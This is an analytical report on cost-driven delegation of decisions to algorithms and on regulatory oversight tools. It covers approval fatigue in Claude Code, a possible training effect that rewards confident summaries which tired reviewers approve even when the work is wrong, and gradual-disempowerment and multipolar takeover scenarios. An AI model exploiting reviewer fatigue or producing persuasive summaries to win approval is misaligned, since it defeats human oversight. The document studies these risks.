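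Delegation can also make it easier to profit from a mistake. Köbis and colleagues have argued that handing an unethical act to an AI distances people from it psychologically and reduces their guilt. Hüholt and Szech cite research by Krügel and colleagues in which people left a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefited them. An insurer whose software wrongly refuses claims is in much the same position, but its motive is hard to distinguish from cost pressure because leaving the error uncorrected also saves money.

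### The evidence side by side

| Study | What varied | What moved | Which explanation gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lordan and Neumark | Minimum wage | Slightly fewer automatable jobs | Cost, for tasks rather than decisions |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Age of the workforce | More robots, no change in computers | Cost, for physical tasks |
| Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey | Whether people saw the algorithm err | Less use after errors | Competence |
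| *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* | Belief in the AI's accuracy | More delegation with stronger belief | Competence |
| Normann and colleagues | Ability to override | More delegation with an override | Competence or a wish for control |
| *Will AI Replace Juniors?* | Complexity of the work | Less willingness to use AI for complex work | Mostly competence |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Cost of using Claude, across tasks | Slightly less use of costlier tasks, after adjustment | Neither, because wages did not vary |
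| Demirer and colleagues | Price of the same AI model | More use of cheaper suppliers | Cost, for choosing a supplier |
| Hüholt and Szech | Type of delegate, and whether the donation was real | More delegation to AI, especially for real donations | Avoiding responsibility |

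## Why delegated decisions are hard to take back

An organisation may discover that its algorithm makes more mistakes than its staff did, and keep the algorithm anyway because it no longer has the staff. The organisation saves money from delegation by cutting reviewers, which makes human decision-making slower and more expensive to restore.

### A claims office over three years

Suppose a claims office has 100 staff who settle 640,000 claims a year. Each claim takes 15 minutes and costs $12 to settle. The office buys an algorithm that proposes an outcome for $0.20 per claim, and a person must approve every proposal. If all 100 people stay and still spend 15 minutes on each claim, the algorithm only adds to costs. The office saves money by cutting staff, and each cut leaves the remaining reviewers less time per claim.

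| | Staff | Time per claim | Staff cost per claim | Recruits needed to go back | Time to train them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the algorithm | 100 | 15 minutes | $12.00 | None | None |
| Year 1 | 50 | 7.5 minutes | $6.00 | 50 | 6 months |
| Year 2 | 20 | 3 minutes | $2.40 | 80 | 12 months |
| Year 3 | 10 | 90 seconds | $1.20 | 90 | 18 months |

The training times assume that an experienced person can train two recruits at once in six months, and that recruits can then train others. In year 3, the ten reviewers train 20 recruits, those 30 people train 60 more, and the last ten recruits need another six months. If the office waits until its ten reviewers have left, or have forgotten how to assess a claim unaided, nobody can train the recruits.

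Real organisations have taken the first two steps. TikTok has cut its moderation teams, and Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each batch refusal. Because these examples come from different companies, they do not show that cutting reviewers causes rushed reviews. The evidence for the later steps is better.

### Approval becomes routine

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and asks the user's permission before running many commands. Partway through each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

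The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and those who got through more requests may just have clicked faster. But real users approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off. The approval rate alone proves little, because most commands are safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more telling. They may judge more carefully when the agent asks about something larger, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

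Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this loss of attention approval fatigue and argue that the design of AI agents makes it worse. Users have to supervise the agent while trying to finish a job. To supervise it properly, they would have to follow long chains of reasoning, plans and actions that the agent produces faster than they can read, so they take shortcuts. In research the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, but even a careful review of the plan will miss anything the agent later does differently.

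The paper reports no experiments of its own, and some of its claims go well beyond what anyone has measured. For example, Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers' fatigue could spoil an AI's training. If developers count each approval as a success, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which tired reviewers approve even when the work is wrong. This is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility.

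They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and the user must follow a whole plan as it unfolds. There is still some evidence that people adapt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. That may work for someone following a single agent, but a claims reviewer with 90 seconds per file has no spare time to do this.

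Anthropic responded to its results by delegating more. An automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown the testers, and in August 2026 the company began replacing human approval with this check as the default for most individual and team users. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

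However, the experiment compared the software with people who were clicking through a stream of requests. It did not test how many dangerous commands they would have caught with fewer requests and more time. The claims office could make a similar comparison in year 3 and find that its algorithm beats reviewers who have 90 seconds per claim, even though the same reviewers beat the algorithm when they had 15 minutes. Managers would then believe that the software was more competent than their staff, partly because their own earlier cuts had reduced the time for each review.

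### Skills fade

People who supervise a machine also gradually lose the ability to do its job themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why with examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only by making decisions and seeing the results. Someone who has watched an automated process for years may therefore be no better than a beginner at running it. But people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation does.

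Operators also need to know what is happening in the plant when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. They may not have been watching closely either, since experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

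The first people to supervise an automated system often used to do the work themselves, so the system may look safer in its early years than it will later. Bainbridge reported concern that automated systems were "riding on" these supervisors' skills, which later operators could not be expected to have. The claims office has the same problem once it replaces its last experienced reviewers with people who have only approved proposals. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. An organisation that automated to save money is unlikely to welcome that expense.

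Only some of this applies to office work. A claims reviewer can usually take a day to study a difficult file, unlike an operator who has to steady a chemical plant within seconds. The argument about knowledge does apply, and researchers have since tested it on doctors.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have got worse at looking without help, but a change in the patients or the season could also have contributed.

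*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear decline in how often doctors in Norway detected polyps after they stopped using AI. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but showed no significant gain or loss afterwards.

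The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a moderate loss of skill would fit both. The Polish study estimated that the odds of finding a growth fell by 31%, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The AI also had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

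Doctors in both studies still did the colonoscopies themselves, with software that only pointed out possible growths. Reviewers who stop assessing claims altogether get much less practice, so they might lose more skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite less direct evidence, such as a study that recorded lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding does not show that they became worse at checking the model's work.

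### An accounting firm that went back

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff at an accounting firm in Northern Europe after it had given up software that had handled fixed-asset accounting for seven years. Fixed-asset accounting tracks how buildings, machinery and other assets lose value. The rules are complicated because a company's accounts and its tax forms can treat the same asset differently, and small mismatches can build up for years before anyone notices.

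The firm dropped the software to simplify its IT systems and replaced it with something less automated. Its accountants then found that they had forgotten how to do the work by hand. One of them, who had been at the firm for 15 years, felt unsure how to do the task. The accountants had to relearn it through laborious practice.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used 25 interviews to work out how this had happened without anyone noticing. As the accountants relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped keeping up their own knowledge and checked the results only roughly, which made them still more dependent on it. The study covers one firm and relies on people's memories of their own skills, but the firm's difficulties after the switch are hard to explain unless those skills had faded.

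According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the manager still thought the software had been highly beneficial and believed that complacency had caught the team off guard. The manager may well be right about the benefit, since seven years of saved work could easily outweigh a difficult period of relearning, and losing a skill is a problem only if the organisation may need it again.

The firm could go back because it still employed the accountants. They had stopped doing only one part of their job, and their general training helped them relearn it.

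Earlier reversals were easier for similar reasons. YouTube had sent its reviewers home rather than dismissing them, so it could soon bring some of them back. Michigan's unemployment agency had kept staff involved in about half of its fraud cases and later returned the rest to them. Meta and the Australian government stopped making many of the decisions, so neither needed people to take over the software's full workload. An insurer cannot do this, because someone has to settle its claims.

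### What a return costs

In year 3, the claims office would have to hire 90 people to go back to human decisions. If each costs $30,000 to recruit and train, the total is $2.7 million, or $1.41 per claim over the next three years. Human decisions also cost $12 per claim, compared with $1.40 for the algorithm and its ten reviewers. Suppose the reviewers are too rushed to catch any errors, which leaves 7% of outcomes wrong, compared with 4% when staff decided for themselves, and that each error does $1,000 of harm.

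| If the office went back to human decisions | Borne share above which it would save money |
|---|---|
| With its experienced staff still in place | 35% |
| With recruits who are as good as the old staff | 40% |
| With recruits who get 5.5% of claims wrong | 80% |

*The calculation covers three years and leaves out the delay while recruits train.*

An office that pays for half the harm would not have delegated if it had known the algorithm's error rate and expected its reviewers to catch nothing. But once it has lost its experienced staff, going back would not save it money within three years, mostly because of the lost skill. Before that loss, using staff costs less than using the algorithm if the office pays for more than 35% of the harm. Hiring costs alone raise that threshold to 40%, and the recruits' extra mistakes raise it to 80%.

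Going back could still make sense over a longer period. Once the recruits were as accurate as the old staff, the office would save $4.40 per claim, or about $2.8 million a year. But a manager would first have to accept several worse years, and Rinta-Kahila points out that organisations with annual or quarterly targets tend to favour whatever helps in the short term.

The office can recover faster by hiring experienced people from competitors, but few will be left if those competitors have also delegated. Each organisation that cuts its staff therefore makes it a little harder for the others to return decisions to people, though it doesn't have to compensate them.

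### How competition could spread delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this process could eventually end humanity's influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of choices that each make sense on their own, even if no AI seeks power.

Economies and states serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and workers spend much of that money on things they want. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and companies would have less reason to produce for them. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them. In the milder version of this future, people would live comfortably but decide very little, and in the worst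 one they could no longer afford food and energy.

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a similar story about individual companies. Managers find that software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. The outcome is the same in another version, where companies automate their engineers before their managers. Critch argues that competition drives the process whichever company or AI takes each step, so shutting down one of them would not stop it.

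Competition can push managers in these stories to delegate even if they don't trust the AI. If claims offices pay for 20% of the harm from their errors, an office with human staff has total costs of $20 per claim, and one with the year 3 arrangement has costs of $15.40. A manager who thinks the algorithm is worse still has to compete with a rival that can charge $4.60 less. However, if the law made offices pay for half the harm, the office with human staff would be $4.40 cheaper per claim, and competition would favour human staff. How far competition leads to delegation therefore depends heavily on who pays for mistakes.

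The broader argument needs four premises:

- Organisations that delegate more gain an advantage over those that delegate less.
- Competition is strong enough to drive out organisations that hold back.
- Organisations cannot easily take decisions back.
- Customers, courts and governments do not correct the result.

The first premise partly depends on how good AI becomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to make better and faster decisions, so their argument relies on competence as well as cost, even if individual managers remain doubtful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. While AI is cheap but unreliable, a company can profit from being more reliable than its rivals if customers can tell the difference. Investment firms, for example, pay human brokers extra to handle difficult trades.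 Customers have more trouble telling which insurer will treat them fairly, because most rarely make a large claim.

Competition is much stronger in some industries than in others. A market maker who updated prices by hand would lose money to faster traders within seconds. Banks rarely named competitive pressure as a reason for adopting credit scores, and decades later few approved small business loans automatically. Critch acknowledges that competitive pressure probably differs between industries, and that companies have sometimes raced to improve their standards. The banks are fairly strong evidence that organisations can decline to delegate for a long time and survive, at least while customers value dealing with a person.

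Reversals are weaker evidence against the third premise than they might seem. YouTube and the accounting firm went back while they still had people who could do the work. Michigan's agency and the Australian government had no competitors to undercut them. None of these cases shows what a company would do if it and its rivals had all dismissed their experts. Even if one company did go back, Critch's argument would still hold as long as cheaper competitors took its customers.

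The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Legal pressure helped end the false debts in Australia and win refunds in Michigan, but it took years, and the people affected had received demands for money that they could challenge. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less visible process, in which each handover may be legal and may even make products cheaper. They answer the objection that voters would step in by arguing that companies would use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Companies already do this to some extent, but governments have often restrained rich industries, and the paper does not measure how much more influence AI would give companies.

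## What cost-driven delegation means for AI oversight

If managers delegate decisions to an algorithm because they think it is competent, a regulator can reduce delegation by showing them that it makes more mistakes than their staff. Accuracy tests, explanations and warnings should then work. But managers who delegate because of cost pressure may already know about the mistakes, and a warning will change little unless it also changes what the organisation pays.

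The firm in the earlier example saves $11.80 per case by using an algorithm with a 7% error rate instead of staff with a 4% error rate. If its managers wrongly believe the two error rates are the same, they will delegate regardless of how much of the harm the firm bears. A test that reveals the true rates will change their decision only if the firm bears more than about 39% of the harm. If it bears 20%, they will keep using the algorithm despite the results. Something like this may have happened with Robodebt, where officials had evidence in 2014 that income averaging was inaccurate and went ahead anyway.

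Testing still matters, because courts and regulators need evidence of errors before they can act on them. But when cost pressure drives delegation, an overseer also needs tools that change the other terms of the cost condition: the saving on each decision, the harm from an error and the organisation's share of that harm.

### Making the organisation pay

Liability and fines raise the share of the harm that a firm bears. In the worked example, a firm pays for good review of doubtful cases once it bears more than 4% of the harm. Without good reviewers, it returns the decisions to staff only once it bears more than 39%. Fairly modest liability can therefore lead a firm to pay for effective review, but getting it to drop a bad algorithm may take much more.

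A regulator can impose liability without knowing whether the algorithm is better than the staff, because a firm with a better algorithm will have less to pay. However, the firm pays only for errors that somebody finds. In the earlier example, an insurer wrongly refuses a $500 claim, 90% of appeals succeed, and each appeal costs $300 to handle. If a regulator also fines the insurer for every refusal overturned on appeal, and 10% of patients appeal, a fine of about $4,700 removes the insurer's gain from wrongly refusing the claim. If only 0.2% appeal, the fine has to be about $277,000.

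Liability has a mixed record in the cases so far. Michigan's claimants waited nearly nine years for a settlement. The Australian government refunded Robodebt's false debts with taxpayers' money, so the officials who designed the scheme paid little of it themselves. Knight Capital was careless even though it would bear its own trading losses.

Insurance could make buyers of AI work face some of these distant costs when they decide whether to delegate. Catalini and colleagues propose that companies sell AI work together with a promise to pay if it goes wrong, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". The seller then has a reason to test the system first and charge more for a worse one, so the price includes part of the cost of future errors. This works only if the buyer would otherwise have to pay for those errors. An insurer that profits from wrongly refusing claims, for example, has no reason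 to buy cover against those refusals.

### Reasons and appeals

People are more likely to challenge an error if they know about the decision and the reason for it. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to send an adverse action notice when they turn down an application. The notice either gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. If the lender relied on a credit report, a second law requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

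OQ, the German borrower whose bank could not explain her SCHUFA score, would have been in a stronger position under these rules. An American lender cannot meet its duty by citing a score it does not understand, so it needs a scoring system that produces reasons. The duty also makes refusals more expensive than approvals, which gives lenders a reason to automate approvals first. Loan Prospector did this, though its designers may have had other reasons.

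American lenders still automated most mortgage underwriting, so the notices did not prevent delegation. The notices also reveal only some errors. An applicant who reads that she has too many unpaid debts can show that the debts belong to someone else. But if the notice correctly says that her debt payments are too high for her income, she cannot tell whether the lender's model gives that ratio too much weight.

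The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar approach to content moderation. Platforms must give users reasons for removing their posts. All but the smallest must also let users complain for free and involve qualified staff in deciding the complaints. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform. If the user wins, however, the platform has to pay the body's fees, which adds a cost to each error that a user pursues this far.

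Low appeal rates at YouTube and American health insurers suggest that few people pursue errors. Appeal rights help the people who use them, but they shift much less of the cost of errors onto organisations than the law's text might suggest.

### Limits that stop the software

A regulator can also require software to block certain actions, however accurate the organisation believes the software is. The SEC, the American securities regulator, did this for trading in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, an arrangement known as naked access. Customers liked it because it was fast and reduced their costs. Some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that suitable controls were in place.

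The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. It would place $720 million of orders in the two minutes someone might take to notice. A person cannot review orders at that speed, but a program can add them up. A program with a $10 million limit would stop the algorithm in less than two seconds.

Under the rule, brokers must check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the checks cover orders typed by people as well as computer-generated ones. The rule therefore applies whether or not anyone counts the software as intelligent.

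On the cost condition, a hard limit caps the harm from a run of errors. It does not make individual decisions more accurate, and bad trades can continue below the limit. The broker also chooses the limit. SEC staff say this takes "reasonable business judgment", but the broker must be able to explain why its figure meaningfully limits its exposure.

Brokers had to comply from July 2011, a year before Knight's disaster, and the SEC punished Knight under this rule. About a decade later, examiners from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, were still finding firms with no limits on some types of order, as FINRA's *Market Access* reports. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes other firms that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. These failures do not show that the rule failed overall, because they are easier to find than the accidents it prevented.

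Limits of this kind suit harms that software can measure before it acts, such as the value of an order. Software cannot directly measure whether a fraud finding is false, but it can detect unusual activity. Michigan could, for example, have programmed MiDAS to pause if fraud findings rose far above their normal number, so that staff could check a sample before the agency demanded any money.

### Requiring a person to review

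Lawmakers often choose human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

Requiring human review makes an algorithm more expensive to use, but how much more depends on what counts as a review. Suppose a full review takes 15 minutes and costs $12, as it did in the claims office. A firm that had to review every case this way would save nothing by using the algorithm and would keep it only if it improved decisions. If a ten-second glance is legally enough, the review costs 13 cents and the firm still saves $11.67 per case. An organisation that delegates to save money will tend to choose the cheapest review that satisfies the law.

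Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the best-known critique of these requirements, surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff can depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. People defer to bad recommendations and override good ones because they are poor at telling them apart.

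Green's second objection is that a requirement people cannot fulfil may do harm. The requirement reassures the public that a faulty algorithm is safe, and the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision when something goes wrong. This resembles what happened between OQ's bank and SCHUFA, except that the blame falls on someone with much less power.

Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. Robodebt's pilot would have counted against it in such a review, but only if officials had disclosed the results.

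Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They accept that it can fail, introduce new errors and create an illusion of control, but argue that organisations can design it to work. Like Britain's data protection regulator, they want overseers to have knowledge, time and the power to intervene, and they add that employers must provide resources and clear responsibilities. They also distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from the people who look for patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. The second role matters for faults like Robodebt's averaging, which reviews of individual cases left in place.

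*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Sterz and colleagues, who say that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the right motivation. Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

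The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and Green wants evidence of that before an agency relies on it. Michigan's fraud cases fall between the two positions, because staff involvement seems to have prevented many false findings but still let through far too many. Neither list of conditions gives a cost-cutting organisation a reason to meet them. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers who are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, and in a commercial firm somebody chose that schedule.

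### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most ambitious legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

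Article 14 covers much of what Gaube and colleagues ask for, particularly knowledge and the power to refuse. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. An insurer could give its doctors a clear explanation, an override button and a warning about automation bias, then expect them to decide a case every few seconds. A court might well find this oversight ineffective, but it would have to decide how much time was enough.

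The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even this rule sets a minimum number of reviewers without requiring a check on how well they review.

The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the Annex III uses and gives their original start date as 2 August 2026. The amendment that postponed it took effect on 27 July, six days before that date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus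 Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

Annex III also covers AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Robodebt would probably not have been covered, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and dividing annual pay by the number of fortnights is ordinary arithmetic. A law that covers only AI will miss some of the decisions that organisations hand to algorithms to save money.

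### Making checks cheaper

An overseer can also try to lower the cost of verification so that organisations find it worthwhile to check more. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products produced things people could judge in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. They suggest that governments treat tools and reliable data for checking AI as public goods, since companies will not pay for enough of them.

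Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) simulate how the cost of human control affects oversight in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*. In their model, either a person or an autonomous AI runs a project, and each error makes further errors more likely for a while. For example, a coding agent might misread a failed test, edit the wrong file and then be misled by the result. A person in control can make these follow-on errors less likely by checking, but cannot prevent the errors that start the chain. A program learns when to switch control between the person and the AI, weighing the quality and stability of the project against the cost of human time, checking and handovers.

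The researchers raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline value and left the AI unchanged. When the AI started in control, the share of time under human control fell from 76.0% to 13.7%, and the average number of errors per run rose from about 5.1 to 6.2. These totals understate the effect on preventable errors, because the settings produce an average of 4.8 errors per run whoever is in control. Oversight could prevent only the remaining knock-on errors, which rose from about 0.25 to 1.4 per run.

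The effect of cost also depended on how easily errors spread.

| How easily one error leads to others | Human control at 0.75 times baseline cost | Human control at 1.25 times baseline cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 2.4% of the time | 0.5% |
| Baseline | 76.0% | 13.7% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 86.5% | 64.0% |

*Results from Yan and colleagues for runs that started with the AI in control.*

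The program leaves the AI in control at either price when errors rarely spread, and mostly pays for a person when they spread easily. Cost matters most between these two extremes, just as a change in wages matters most to a firm near its threshold for delegating.

This is a model, not evidence about real organisations. Yan and colleagues built the trade-off between cost and risk into the simulation, so it could hardly have shown that managers ignore cost. They also found that earlier errors helped predict later ones in records of real AI agents, but one of their two tests included only 52 errors. The model is more useful as a warning that oversight can shrink sharply when it becomes more expensive, even if nobody thinks the AI has improved.

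It makes sense to spend a limited review budget where it does the most good. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) develops this idea mathematically and tests it mainly in simulations. A simple version estimates the benefit of a review by multiplying the chance of an error, the chance that a reviewer catches it and the harm it would do. A review that costs $12 and catches 70% of errors would then be worth its cost if the chance of an error multiplied by its harm came to more than about $17.

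| Type of claim | Error rate | Harm per error | Harm prevented per review | Saving to a firm that bears 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refund | 2% | $200 | $2.80 | $0.56 |
| Ordinary claim | 7% | $1,000 | $49 | $9.80 |
| Refusal of treatment | 20% | $3,000 | $420 | $84 |

*Invented figures.*

Reviewing routine refunds wastes money, and requiring it would take reviewers away from cases where people could lose far more. A firm would choose to review only decisions to refuse treatment, although society would also gain from review of ordinary claims. Better targeting of reviews therefore helps most when combined with liability or a legal minimum level of review.

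Azevedo also gives a formula for how much review a quality target requires. If the AI is right with probability σ, reviewers catch a share c of its errors and the target is p, they must review at least

(p − σ) / ((1 − σ)·c)

of the cases. For an algorithm that is right 93% of the time, a target of 96% and reviewers who catch 70% of errors, this comes to 61%. If rushed reviewers catch only 10%, the answer is more than 400%, so they cannot meet the target even by looking at every case. A regulator could use this to set a standard for results and let the organisation work out how many reviewers it needs.

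Independent audits could spread the cost of checking, because many customers can rely on the same audit. Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits apply to the companies that build the models, so they will not show whether an insurer using a model gives its doctors time to read the files, or whether the model makes fewer mistakes than the doctors did on that insurer's claims.

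### When more review makes decisions worse

Strict review can also keep bad human decisions in place, such as those of the underwriters in Freddie Mac's comparison or the merchants at the car-parts retailer. Green, although a critic of government algorithms, cites evidence that even judges often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms. A law that lets a person reverse any output does not ensure that the reversals improve decisions.

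This objection gets stronger as AI becomes more accurate. If the algorithm in the worked example improved to a 3% error rate while staff stayed at 4%, requiring staff to decide every case would cost $11.80 more per decision and cause an average of $10 of extra harm. Every firm would then gain by delegating, whatever its borne share. The public might still see human approval as safer, even where an automated check catches far more than approval-fatigued people do, as with Claude Code.

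This is a good argument against requiring the same human review everywhere, but it does not remove the need for oversight. An algorithm that is accurate on average can still be worse for some groups of people. An organisation may also measure accuracy by its own interests. For example, an insurer might count a wrongful refusal as a success if the patient never appeals. And if the algorithm later gets worse, managers who have dismissed their experienced staff may find it too expensive to go back to human decisions.

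Liability adapts to improving AI better than a fixed review requirement does. A firm that has to pay for its errors will delegate when the algorithm is better than a person and hesitate when it is worse, without waiting for lawmakers to change the rules. Review requirements are easier to defend where the people harmed are unlikely to discover the error or get compensation, because liability is weakest there.

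### What an overseer should measure

Review time is the easiest measure to collect. A very short time, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, shows that the reviewer could not have examined the patient's file properly, but a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. The override rate is harder to interpret. In the following example, reviewers at two offices override the algorithm equally often.

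| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical review time | 6 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Cases overridden | 1% | 1% |
| Overrides that were right | 95% | 75% |
| Algorithm's outcomes that were wrong | 1.2% | 7% |
| Outcomes still wrong after review | 0.3% | 6.5% |

*Invented figures.*

Only the last three rows show whether oversight is good or bad. To fill them in, an independent checker has to recheck a random sample of cases without knowing what the algorithm proposed or what the reviewer did. The sample should include cases where nobody complained.

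The overseer needs to know the error rate both before and after human review. Azevedo calls looking only at the final results "masking". If an AI is right 80% of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, 94% of the final decisions are right. A manager who sees only the 94% may conclude that the AI no longer needs reviewers, but dismissing them would raise the error rate from 6% to 20%.

An overseer can use appeal records alongside the random sample to compare how often people appeal against wrong decisions and right ones. This shows whether the people who suffer errors are using their right to appeal. A low appeal rate among people with good cases suggests that the notices are unclear or the process is too difficult. When an appeal succeeds, the overseer should also check whether the organisation corrected the rule that led to the decision or only the decision itself.

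The borne share is probably the hardest to measure, because some harm is never priced and some lawsuits are filed years later. Even a rough estimate would help. Suppose a check of 1,000 cases finds 70 errors that did $70,000 of harm, and the organisation has paid $3,500 of that in refunds and compensation. Its borne share so far is 5%. If its staff would have made 40 errors on the same cases and the algorithm saves $11.80 per case, the organisation is still financially better off with the algorithm. Telling it about the 30 additional errors is unlikely to change its decision.
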